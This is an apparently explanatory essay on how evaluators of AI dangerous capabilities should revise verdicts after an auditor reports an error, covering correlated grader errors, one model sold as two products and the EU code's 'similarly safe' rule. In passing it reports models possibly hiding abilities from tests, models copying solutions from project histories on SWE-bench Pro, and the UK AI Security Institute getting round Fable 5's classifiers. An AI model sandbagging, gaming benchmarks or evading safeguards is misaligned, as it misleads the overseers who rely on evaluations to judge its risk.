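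That kind of dependence is harmless on a bus, but with the verdicts it could justify two evaluators in contradicting each other on the same evidence. Suppose the limit is 18 and two evaluators share the same files. One drops V4 and V17, and the other drops V5 and V9. The first has to conclude that the dangerous model is 4 or 17, and the second that it is 5 or 9, though neither can point to anything the other has missed.

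### Letting the order decide

She might instead go through her files in order, using a rule Kyburg considers, which is to accept each highly probable statement that is consistent with what you have already accepted. Starting from model 1, she would accept V1 to V19 and then have to reject V20, because the first 19 verdicts and the auditor's report rule it out. If she started from model 20 and worked back, she would conclude that model 1 was the dangerous one. Either way, her account of which models are below the threshold would be consistent and complete, with a 5 per cent chance of being right. As Smith says of lottery beliefs, it would be odd for one belief to be less justified than another just because you formed it later, when your evidence for both is equally good.

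Kyburg also describes a more cautious rule, from Choh Man Teng, that calculates the probability of each new statement given those already accepted. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. V1 passes at 0.95. Given V1, the probability of V2 is 18/19, and the probability keeps falling with each verdict she adds. The eleventh verdict just passes, at 9/10, and the twelfth fails, at 8/9. She therefore believes 11 verdicts, suspends judgement on nine, and does not accuse any particular model. This is an improvement, but which 11 she believes still depends on the order in which she considers them, and there are 167,960 possible sets of 11.

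Kyburg points out that pooling the results of different orders doesn't help. If she believes every verdict that at least one order allows, she believes all 20 and her beliefs are inconsistent again, but if she believes only what every order allows, she believes none of the 20.

### Believing all but the false one

Littlejohn rejected the advice to drop only the false verdict because the person who holds the verdicts can't tell which one is false. It also seems suspicious that this person could be entitled to believe exactly the 19 true ones.

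If she could also combine the verdicts, she could deduce which model was dangerous. Fallibilists faced the same problem about knowledge, and *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions* (2023) presents it as a dilemma. Learning that exactly one claim in a set is false should neither destroy a person's knowledge of the true claims nor let her work out which one is false. But if she can know whatever follows from what she knows, it must do one or the other.

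An externalist might reply that this describes which beliefs are in good standing and was never meant as advice. That may be so, and V13 does differ from the other verdicts in being false. But she already knew that one verdict was false, and she wanted to know what to believe when she couldn't tell which.

Littlejohn credits Sam Carter with the suggestion that it may be definite that at least some of her beliefs are not rational, but indefinite which ones. This requires neither a lottery nor a hidden fact about model 13. Similarly, a man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, though there may be no fact about which strand made the difference.

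Littlejohn replies, in one sentence, that this view is either objectionably arbitrary or externalist. One way to develop his reply is to ask what the rationality of her beliefs depends on. If it depends on her evidence, all 20 verdicts have the same status, and dividing them into rational and irrational would treat equal evidence unequally. If it depends on which verdict is false, the division is definite, because V13 is false. Carter could answer that unequal treatment is harmless as long as nobody has to make the division. But the head of evaluations has to make it if she is to give up some verdicts and keep others, and the suggestion doesn't help her do that.

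### What breaks the tie

An evaluator may reasonably drop some verdicts and keep the rest if she has a reason to suspect the ones she drops more than the others. The simplest such reason is weaker evidence. If half the test runs on model 20 crashed, she has an obvious reason to suspect V20, the verdict on that model. Francesco Praolini objects that a report that doesn't identify which claim is false should not defeat only some of the claims. Smith answers that the report counts equally against every claim, but that the claims with the weakest support are the least able to withstand it.

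Relying on slight differences in evidence can lead you to accept an improbable conclusion, though. Kyburg makes this point against Keith Lehrer, who proposed that you should accept a highly probable statement only if it is more probable than anything that conflicts with it. In a lottery where each ticket has a slightly better chance than the one before, you would accept that the first ticket will lose, since it has the worst chance. With that ticket ruled out, you would accept that the second will lose, and so on until you conclude that the last ticket will win, even though its chance of winning may be tiny.

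The normic view has a similar consequence. Suppose a few crashed test runs leave V20 with less support than each of the other verdicts. Then, in the most normal worlds where the auditor is right, V20 is the only false verdict. So the head of evaluations would be justified in believing that model 20 was dangerous, even though the crashed runs seem to justify only suspending judgement about it. Such cases would be rarer if each degree of justification were a large step, as Smith suggests it might be.

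A Lockean can respond less drastically. Suppose V20 is twice as likely as any other verdict to be the false one. Then V20 has a 19/21 chance of being true (about 0.905), and each of the others has a 20/21 chance (about 0.952). If her threshold for belief is 0.92, she drops V20 and keeps the other 19. She doesn't conclude that model 20 is dangerous, because the probability of that is below 0.1.

The other kind of tie-breaker is a connection between verdicts. Smith notes that some answers are connected by their content and others by a shared source. Suppose the head of evaluations finds strong evidence that models 6 and 13 are the same model under two names. As before, an exactly-one report then gives her less reason to suspect V6 or V13 than the other verdicts, even if her tests of both models were rather weak. An at-least-one report does not have this effect. Smith explains the effect by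 the principle that a person's justification for whatever a proposition entails is at least as strong as their justification for the proposition itself. If the head of evaluations has strong justification for believing that the two verdicts are either both right or both wrong, she has at least as strong a justification for believing that neither is the only mistake.

Two verdicts are relevantly similar, for a particular person and a particular report of error, when her evidence supports them equally well and gives her no more reason to think one is the reported error than the other. The models need not be alike. Verdicts on two unrelated models might be relevantly similar, and verdicts on two copies of one model might not be if they rest on very different tests. Equal support and epistemic independence together guarantee relevant similarity, but the verdicts don't have to be independent.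 If every verdict depends on the others in the same way, none of them stands out as the likely mistake.

Neither the order of testing nor a wish to keep the verdict on the laboratory's best-selling model breaks a tie between equally supported verdicts. Some philosophers think that practical or moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. On their view, an evaluator could drop the verdict on a widely used model and keep an equally supported verdict on one that never left the laboratory. But even they would not say that the widely used model was more likely to be dangerous.

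### Losing justification without noticing

If nothing breaks the tie, she could keep all 20 verdicts while she looks for the error. Smith defends something like this in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He accepts that the quiz-taker may rationally keep all her answers, but denies that this refutes the consistency principle, because he thinks a belief can still be rational after it has lost its justification.

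His main example is a version of a familiar puzzle. Anita knows that one of two men always tells the truth and that the other always lies. A generally reliable friend has told her that the man on the right is the truth-teller, and she justifiably believes it. She then hears someone ask this man what the other man would say if asked whether he was the truth-teller. He answers that the other man would say no. His answer gives him away:

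1. Either man would claim to be the truth-teller, one of them honestly and the other falsely. So the other man would in fact say yes.
2. The man on the right says that the other man would say no, which is false.
3. So the man on the right is the liar.

Smith thinks Anita loses her justification as soon as she hears the answer, since her evidence now rules out what she believes. Lockeans would agree because her belief is no longer probable, and Dutant and Littlejohn would agree because it is no longer probably knowledge.

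But even an expert logician needs a moment to work this out. If Anita had to point to the truth-teller immediately, she would do best to trust her friend and point to the man on the right. If she dropped her belief immediately, she would be acting on a hunch. Smith argues that you can be criticised for giving up a belief for a bad reason, just as you can for forming one. He cites Abelard Podgorski's related point that an instantaneous change of mind could not be a response to the evidence.

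Smith calls this opaque defeat, which happens when you receive evidence that defeats a belief but can't immediately see its significance. For a short time, Anita's belief is unjustified because of how it relates to her evidence, but still rational because keeping it is her best option. Smith says the belief is on "borrowed time", since she will have to give it up once she has thought the matter through.

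Dutant and Littlejohn use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably, so they might say that Anita's belief stops being justified and stops being rational at the same time. Smith doesn't much mind which words people use, as long as they accept that the belief loses one kind of good standing before another. He is wary of explaining the difference by saying that Anita falls short of an ideal reasoner, because someone who could do logic instantly would never face her choice, and it is hard to say what such a person would do in her place.

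### Provisional belief

The quiz is opaque in a different way. The quiz-taker can see immediately that her beliefs are inconsistent and, if she accepts the consistency principle, that at least one answer has lost its justification, but she can't see which one. To find out, she would have to compare her evidence for 100 answers and consider all the connections between them.

If she drops every answer, or a random selection, she will very probably give up some beliefs that are still justified. Even if she dropped exactly the right ones, it would be by luck. Keeping them all means keeping some that are unjustified. Philosophers have traditionally paid more attention to the duty not to hold unjustified beliefs, but Smith thinks there are also duties to keep beliefs, and that these can matter as much. Someone who threw out all her answers to restore consistency would be scrupulous but rather fickle.

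She should hold them somewhat differently, however. Smith borrows Julia Staffel's distinction between terminal attitudes, which result from completed reasoning, and transitional attitudes, which serve as placeholders while the reasoning continues. On the normic view, the quiz-taker's beliefs become transitional when she hears from the quizmaster. She may keep them as a stop-gap while she tries to find the mistake, most naturally by looking for more evidence. She could ask the quizmaster which answer was wrong, or look the answers up. The head of evaluations could likewise question the auditor or run some tests again. Smith sets no time limit, but if the quiz-taker stopped looking, her beliefs could hardly still count as a stop-gap.

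On Littlejohn's view, the beliefs are not provisional in this way. Learning that only one of 100 letters is wrong may make each belief more secure. Smith suspects this is too comfortable. He thinks a quiz-taker who felt no urge to restore consistency would be complacent, and that her choice feels like a dilemma in which she does something wrong whatever she decides.

He seems right that she shouldn't be content, but Littlejohn can explain why without calling her beliefs unjustified. She knows that one of them is false, which is reason enough to look for it. Someone who has received 100 letters about deaths in the family would be desperate to learn which relative was alive, even if it were still reasonable to grieve for each of them. The head of evaluations knows that one of her models is dangerous, so she has an urgent reason to search, whether or not she is still justified in believing V7.

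### When the records show that the verdicts are equal

So far, the defence of provisional belief has depended on the quiz-taker not knowing how well supported her answers are. If they are independent and equally well supported, the normic view implies that they have all lost their justification. Smith says she may still keep them, because the equality would be almost impossible for her to detect. But he concedes in a footnote that if she correctly worked out that they were independent and equally justified, she would have to give them all up. He adds that she has no duty to attempt this reasoning and would almost certainly come across new evidence before she finished.

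That is a safe assumption about a quiz, since people don't keep records of how they learned that Sacramento is the capital of California, but laboratories do keep records of their evaluations. Suppose the records show that all 20 models went through the same tests, with the same number of runs and equally clear results, and that nothing connects one verdict with another. The head of evaluations could read them in an afternoon. The defeat would then be about as opaque as it was for Anita, who needed only to think for a minute, and by Smith's own account the head of evaluations would have to give up all 20 verdicts by the end of the day.

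She would not be giving up any justified beliefs, since on the normic view none of the 20 is still justified. She would also be giving them up for the right reason. Smith compares a case of equal support to a lottery in which each claim is a ticket and the one false claim is the winner. Once she has read the records, she can see that believing V7 amounts to believing that a particular ticket has lost.

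A defender of provisional belief might answer that the records show only that the laboratory treated the models equally. The same test can support one verdict better than another, for example if one model was more likely to hide what it could do. Independence is even harder to establish when the models are related. So she may have found no difference in support between the verdicts without showing that there is none. Smith's concession applies only to someone who has correctly concluded that the verdicts are equally supported.

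This answer works when the records are thin, but when they are thorough, an evaluator's failure to find a difference is good evidence that there isn't one. If she kept hoping for an undiscovered difference, she would also have to explain why she was so sure of her conclusions about the models, which she drew from the same records.

She might answer instead that better evidence is coming. If the auditor promises to name the faulty verdict tomorrow morning, giving up all 20 tonight seems pointless. But Smith allowed the quiz-taker to wait because new evidence would arrive before she could work out what to give up, and the head of evaluations has already worked that out. She would need a different argument for keeping the verdicts overnight, perhaps that giving up 20 beliefs and taking back 19 the next day is more trouble than it is worth. That is a practical reason for keeping the verdicts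 as working assumptions, but it doesn't obviously give her a reason to be convinced of them.

A comparison with a careless laboratory is also uncomfortable for Smith. If the laboratory's records are a mess, its head of evaluations can't tell whether the verdicts are equally supported, and she may keep believing them for longer than her careful colleague. Smith could reply that her beliefs are no better justified, that she is to blame for the mess, and that her colleague has just discovered something she hasn't found out yet. That seems a fair reply, because new information often obliges people to give up beliefs they could reasonably have kept without it.

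Littlejohn's letters are harder to explain away. Suppose the recipient notices that the writers are equally reliable and their reports independent, and then learns that exactly one letter is wrong. If Smith's concession is correct, she must give up her belief in each of the 100 deaths. Most people would find that just as hard to accept as if she had never noticed that the letters were equally trustworthy. Anyone who agrees, and who thinks the head of evaluations may go on believing all 20 verdicts after reading her records, cannot rely on opaque defeat and must reject the consistency principle.

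## What changes when verdicts on related models rest on the same evidence?

Records showing that 20 verdicts are equally supported may also give a reason to doubt that the verdicts are independent. If every model went through the same tests, one fault in the tests could have undermined all the verdicts, so learning that one is wrong might count against the other 19. How much depends on what the verdicts have in common.

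### Separate runs and carried-over results

"Identical evidence" can mean separate runs or a carried-over result. In the first case, the laboratory gives each of the 20 models the same test and gets 20 reassuring results. In the second, it tests one reference model and concludes that the other 19 are also below the threshold because they are so similar to it.

Separate runs can go wrong one at a time. Perhaps the software crashed halfway through model 13's test and counted the missing tasks as failures, which made the model look harmless. Or model 13 may be just above the threshold and have happened to fail a few tasks it can usually do. For all 20 verdicts to be wrong, the tests would have to share a flaw, such as tasks that don't measure the dangerous capability or too little time for every model. Even with such a flaw, all 20 verdicts would be true if none of the models were dangerous.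 They are all false only if the test misses the danger and every model has it, which is much more likely when the models are closely related.

A verdict carried over from a reference model will be wrong for just one relative when that relative differs from the reference in some way that matters. Model 13, for example, might have had extra training in chemistry or access to tools that the reference lacked. But if the reference was wrongly judged safe, the models most similar to it are probably dangerous too. Strong evidence of similarity therefore makes it safer to carry over a correct verdict, but also makes it more likely that a mistaken verdict will be wrong for the relatives as well. The exception is when the reference is more capable than all its relatives, since it could be above the threshold while they are below it.

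Carrying a result over to related models also makes support for the verdicts unequal. The verdict on a relative depends on both the reference model's result and the claim that the two models are similar, so it usually has weaker support than the verdict on the reference model. If the gap is large enough to count as a difference in degree of justification on Smith's account, then under his Principle of Differential Defeat, the head of evaluations could go on believing the verdict on the reference model after a report that at least one verdict is wrong, but would have to give up the other 19.

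### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose the 20 verdicts come from separate runs, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared flaw has made them all wrong. Without such a flaw, each verdict has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. These invented figures show how differently three pieces of bad news can affect confidence in V7.

1. V7 can be wrong because of the flaw or on its own account. Its initial chance of being wrong is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03) = 0.0494, or 4.9 per cent.
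2. The chance that V1 and V7 are both wrong is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03²) = 0.0209.
3. If the head of evaluations discovers that V1 is wrong, the chance that V7 is wrong too is 0.0209/0.0494, or about 42 per cent.
4. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 × 0.97²⁰ = 0.533, so the chance of at least one error is 0.467. An at-least-one report therefore raises V7's chance of being wrong to 0.0494/0.467, or about 10.6 per cent.
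5. An exactly-one report rules out the flaw, which would have made all 20 verdicts wrong. That leaves V7 with the usual 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, or 5 per cent.

The table compares these results with what would follow if each verdict had the same 4.9 per cent chance of error but the errors were independent.

| What she learns | Chance V7 is wrong, with a possible shared flaw | Chance V7 is wrong, with independent errors | Chance of the shared flaw |
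|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2% |
| V1 is right | 3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| V1 is wrong | 42.3% | 4.9% | 40.5% |
| At least one of the 20 is wrong | 10.6% | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| Exactly one of the 20 is wrong | 5% | 5% | 0% |

If errors are independent, she would be glad to learn that V1 was wrong, because she could drop it and keep the rest. If there may be a shared flaw, this is the worst news in the table. The flaw accounts for about two-fifths of the cases in which V1 is wrong, so each of the other 19 verdicts now has only a 58 per cent chance of being right. A report that at least one verdict is wrong is much weaker evidence of the flaw, because there was a 46 per cent chance of at least one error even without the flaw. It can still change what a Lockean with a belief threshold of 0.9 may believe. If errors are independent, she may keep all 20 verdicts after this report, since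 each is 92.2 per cent likely to be right. If there may be a shared flaw, she must give them all up, since each is only 89.4 per cent likely to be right.

The figure of 10.6 per cent applies if the auditor checked all 20 verdicts and reported only that at least one was wrong. Suppose instead he checked one verdict at random, found it wrong, and for confidentiality said only that at least one of the 20 was wrong. The chance of the flaw is then 40.5 per cent, as it was when she knew the error was in V1. There is a 1 in 20 chance that he checked V7, in which case it is wrong. If he checked another verdict, V7 has a 42.3 per cent chance of being wrong. Its overall chance of being wrong is therefore about 45 per cent. The auditor's report is the same in both cases, so she needs to ask how many verdicts he checked.

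She also needs to ask how he checked the verdicts. A report that exactly one is wrong rules out the flaw only if he would have noticed it. If he just reran the laboratory's tests, he might catch a crashed run but would get the same misleading results from a bad set of tasks. His "exactly one" would then count only ordinary errors, so the chance of the flaw would stay at 2 per cent and V7's chance of being wrong would be 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.05), or 6.9 per cent. The example assumes that the auditor is reliable, but a real auditor might have earned an excellent record by finding ordinary errors.

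Even a perfect audit may not rule out a milder flaw. Suppose the flaw would give each verdict a 10 per cent chance of being wrong instead of making them all wrong. One error in 20 is then about as likely with the flaw as without it, so a report that exactly one verdict is wrong lowers the flaw's probability only from 2 to 1.6 per cent. V7 still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

When a result is carried over from one model to its relatives, an error in the original verdict affects the others more than an error in one of them affects the original. Let model 1 be the reference, with a 2 per cent chance that its verdict is wrong, and suppose that all 19 relatives are dangerous if it is. Otherwise each relative has an independent 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the reference turns out to be dangerous, all the other verdicts are wrong too. If one relative turns out to be dangerous,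 there is a 40.5 per cent chance that the reference is too. If a report shows that at least one verdict is wrong, the chance of error is 4.4 per cent for the reference and 11 per cent for each relative. If it shows that exactly one is wrong, the reference verdict must be right, because an error there would make the other 19 wrong as well, and each relative has a 1 in 19 chance of being the dangerous model.

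### A test that could not have found the danger

Even if exactly one verdict is wrong, as the auditor says, the test may never have been able to detect the dangerous capability. If only model 13 has the capability, such a test would give one wrong verdict, and the other 19 would be right by luck. The probabilities don't reflect this possibility.

Whether the verdicts rest on the same evidence hardly matters to a Lockean, since each is still 95 per cent likely to be true, but it matters a great deal on Dutant and Littlejohn's probable-knowledge view. If a crashed run explains the error about model 13, that error is like a quiz-taker's mistake on an unrelated question, and the head of evaluations can still know that model 12 is below the threshold. But if the test was useless for every model, she is in the same position as a laboratory that tested nothing and has only the auditor's odds.

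She may not know which position she is in. On the probable-knowledge view with a threshold of 0.9, she would have to give up all 20 verdicts if there were even a 10 per cent chance that the test was useless, although none would have become less likely to be true.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Studies of correlated errors in language models provide the measurements closest to the invented figures. They mostly cover wrong answers to questions rather than wrong verdicts about danger, but shared wrong answers are evidence of how alike the models are. Models also often grade tests, and a mistake that several graders share can become a shared flaw in the verdicts.

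*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, against about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent at random.

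When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. One pair of related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so almost every time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A laboratory therefore can't assume that models are independent just because they have different makers. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question.

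Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Texts that compress well together share patterns, even if they are about different things. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they compared the 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks. Pairs with less similar patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after controls for capability and similarity of meaning. The direction was the same on all ten benchmarks, but they could exclude an association of zero on only four. Even the least similar fifth of pairs shared more wrong answers than chance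 would predict. These results suggest that similar writing is some evidence that two models will fail in similar ways, but it is far too weak to justify applying a verdict about one model's danger to another.

The studies of graders are more relevant to the 20 verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. There were 51 items that all nine models got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together.

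Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert this into a number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For the nine models this gives about 2.2. By coincidence, the errors in the shared-flaw calculation also have a correlation of 0.39, so the laboratory's 20 verdicts are equivalent to only about 2.4 independent ones. Some of the correlation in Kohli's study may come from items with no clear answer, since a third of the items were from the group on which people disagreed most. But differences in difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli also found a similar lack of independence when the models chose between pairs of responses.

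The problem seems to persist in more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as judges from the same one (0.40). An auditor who swaps the laboratory's grader for a rival company's may therefore gain little independence.

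Even very closely related models make partly different errors. Hossain and colleagues compared two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for training. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models but far below 1. The correlation fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mixed panel of 11 models was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three leading models alone.

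Hossain and colleagues also warn against relying on the average correlation. The average rises when most judges share a mistake, but when only a small group shares one, it can fall even though the majority vote becomes less reliable. Similarly, if five of the laboratory's models had all learned to hide the same ability, that would be a serious problem, yet the average over all 190 pairs of verdicts might look reassuring.

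Two other studies provide weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reported an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The human figures come from other questions, however, and some correlation is inevitable because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but one of the comparisons rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the answer key.

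The direction of a grader's mistakes matters as well as their number. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. In a test for dangerous capabilities, overrating leads to false alarms, but underrating is more worrying because it could let a dangerous model pass. A laboratory that grades 20 new models with an older, weaker one therefore risks underrating all of them.

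### One model released as two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two models have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to the general public, with additional classifiers that monitor requests for cyberattacks, dangerous biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier detects one of these, most of Anthropic's interfaces pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

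Anthropic tests the shared model's capabilities on Mythos 5 and applies some of the results to both products. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says that Fable 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, will be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. This is a strong argument about what the weights can do. If testers missed a dangerous ability in Mythos 5, Fable 5 has it too, though Fable 5's classifiers might or might not block users from getting it. Identical weights are not evidence about the classifiers, so it is sensible that the system card also includes tests of Fable 5's behaviour with its safeguards on.

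Fable 5's verdict on cyberattacks depends almost entirely on those classifiers. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, and it doesn't report separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5. It reasons that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests and Opus 4.8 took over. In one test, where a model tries to turn known faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

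Much would change if the classifiers failed. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in only 8.8 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within hours and got answers to single questions about cyberattacks. This shows how the verdict on Fable 5 alone could be wrong, because no test of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off could reveal a hole in safeguards that only Fable 5 has. The Institute's result doesn't show that the safeguards would fail during a long attack, and Anthropic judges overall that breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

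Anthropic also used results from one version of the model to assess another. Its biological red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help, used an earlier version with harmlessness safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is plausible, and Anthropic ran some other biological tests on the final model, but a direct comparison would have been stronger evidence.

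Evaluators can also infer a weaker model's limits from a stronger model's. If a model can't replace a laboratory's senior researchers, a less capable model presumably can't either. Anthropic reasoned this way about Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when it considered the risk that AI might greatly accelerate research. It could not do so for Mythos 5, its most capable model yet, so it assessed that risk directly. The inference works for capabilities but not for good behaviour. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was more capable than Opus 4.8 and did slightly better in Anthropic's alignment tests, but Mythos 5, which was more capable than either, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

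Like the products they succeeded in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model in two products, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the European code

European rules let a company rely on similarity between models with different weights. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company must compare the two models separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

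To count as a safe reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the publication of the chapter in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

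The evidence for a reference can therefore be quite thin. An older model can qualify without the full assessment if the company knows it well and has no reason to think it dangerous, but a newer one needs much better evidence.

A relative must then meet three conditions of its own. First, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the relative to cause the harm in question. Second, the relative's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the relative riskier. The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors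 and gaps in its knowledge, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

These conditions are more explicit about similarity than anything in Anthropic's card, as they must be when the weights differ. Under the benchmark condition, a model's result can be applied only to models that score no higher, much like Anthropic's inference from stronger models to weaker ones. But models with equal scores can have different abilities, because they may reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. A benchmark that misses a danger in the reference will probably miss it in the relative too. The condition about known differences helps only if the company already knows which differences matter.

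The status also reduces outside scrutiny. A company doesn't need to have independent evaluators test a similarly safe model for that risk, or give them the free access after release that it would otherwise have to provide. This exemption makes sense if outsiders have examined the reference model thoroughly, because confirming one verdict by an independent method can rule out a shared flaw, as it did in the table. It is harder to defend if the reference model qualified only because it was on the market early enough.

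The code does provide for errors that spread from a reference to its relatives. If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped for the relative. The relative can keep its status during that time, rather like the beliefs that Smith describes as living on borrowed time. Discovering that a relative is dangerous may also be reasonable grounds for doubting the reference. The code gives a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a model's safety report.

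An error is harder to handle when the laboratory does not know which verdict is wrong. Suppose it has one reference and 19 relatives that it treats as similarly safe, and the auditor reports that exactly one of the 20 is dangerous. If a dangerous reference would have meant that all 19 relatives were dangerous too, the reference cannot be the dangerous model, and the six-month rule does not apply. Each relative has a 1 in 19 chance of being the dangerous one. The laboratory may treat a relative as similarly safe only if it has no reasonable grounds to think that model riskier than the reference, and the code does not specify whether a 1 in 19 chance counts as reasonable grounds.

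## What do errors found in real AI evaluations show about the verdicts that remain?

The auditor in the running example counts wrong verdicts. Real auditors of AI evaluations often count something else, such as faulty questions, or find a mistake in a calculation. Four corrections from 2026 are of these kinds. A reader has to trace the error from the question to the score, and then to the conclusion, to tell whether a particular verdict still holds.

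### Faulty items, wrong scores and wrong verdicts

An item is a single question or task in a test, and it is faulty if its marking can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. A score is wrong if it differs from what the model would have got with no faulty items and honest work. A verdict is wrong if the model is really on the other side of the threshold.

A faulty item doesn't always make the score wrong. If the answer key for a maths problem is mistaken, a model that couldn't have solved the problem anyway loses nothing. Two faults can also cancel out, when one item rejects a good answer and another accepts a bad one. A wrong score doesn't always make the verdict wrong either. Suppose a laboratory counts a model as dangerous if it can do at least 50 of 100 tasks, and ten of the tasks are faulty. A model that scored 20 could have deserved 30 at most, so it would still be below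 the threshold, but a model that scored 45 could have deserved 55, so its verdict might be wrong.

If a fraction f of the items are faulty, repairing them can move a score by at most f in either direction, so those faults can't overturn a verdict if the score is further than f from the threshold. An evaluator who knows the rate of faulty items can therefore sometimes clear a verdict without identifying them. This test doesn't cover faults that nobody has counted.

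Scores can also be wrong when every question is sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks. Even a correct score can lead to a wrong verdict if the test doesn't measure the dangerous capability.

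### SWE-bench Verified and a ten-task lead

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 tasks, were flawed.

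In about 49 of them, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests looks for a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem but uses another name will fail. In about 26 others, the tests check functionality that the report doesn't mention. One report describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining seven or so have other flaws.

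The audit shows that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. The rate of 59.4 per cent among the 138 audited tasks can't be applied to all 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task hard to pass, so they should be much more common among the tasks o3 kept failing than among the rest.

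Overly strict tests are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 regularly passed them. Overly lenient tests could be common there, and an audit of failures is a poor way to find them because lenient tests let models pass. Similarly, a laboratory that double-checks only its alarming results may find many false alarms, but it will never find a dangerous model that it wrongly cleared.

Suppose model A passes 400 of the 500 tasks and model B passes 390. The table shows how A's ten-task lead could change if the laboratory removed 82 flawed tasks and scored the models on the remaining 418.

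| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, out of 500 | 400 (80.0%) | 390 (78.0%) |
| Out of 418, if both had failed every flawed task | 400 (95.7%) | 390 (93.3%) |
| Out of 418, if A had passed 31 flawed tasks and B had passed 10 | 369 (88.3%) | 380 (90.9%) |

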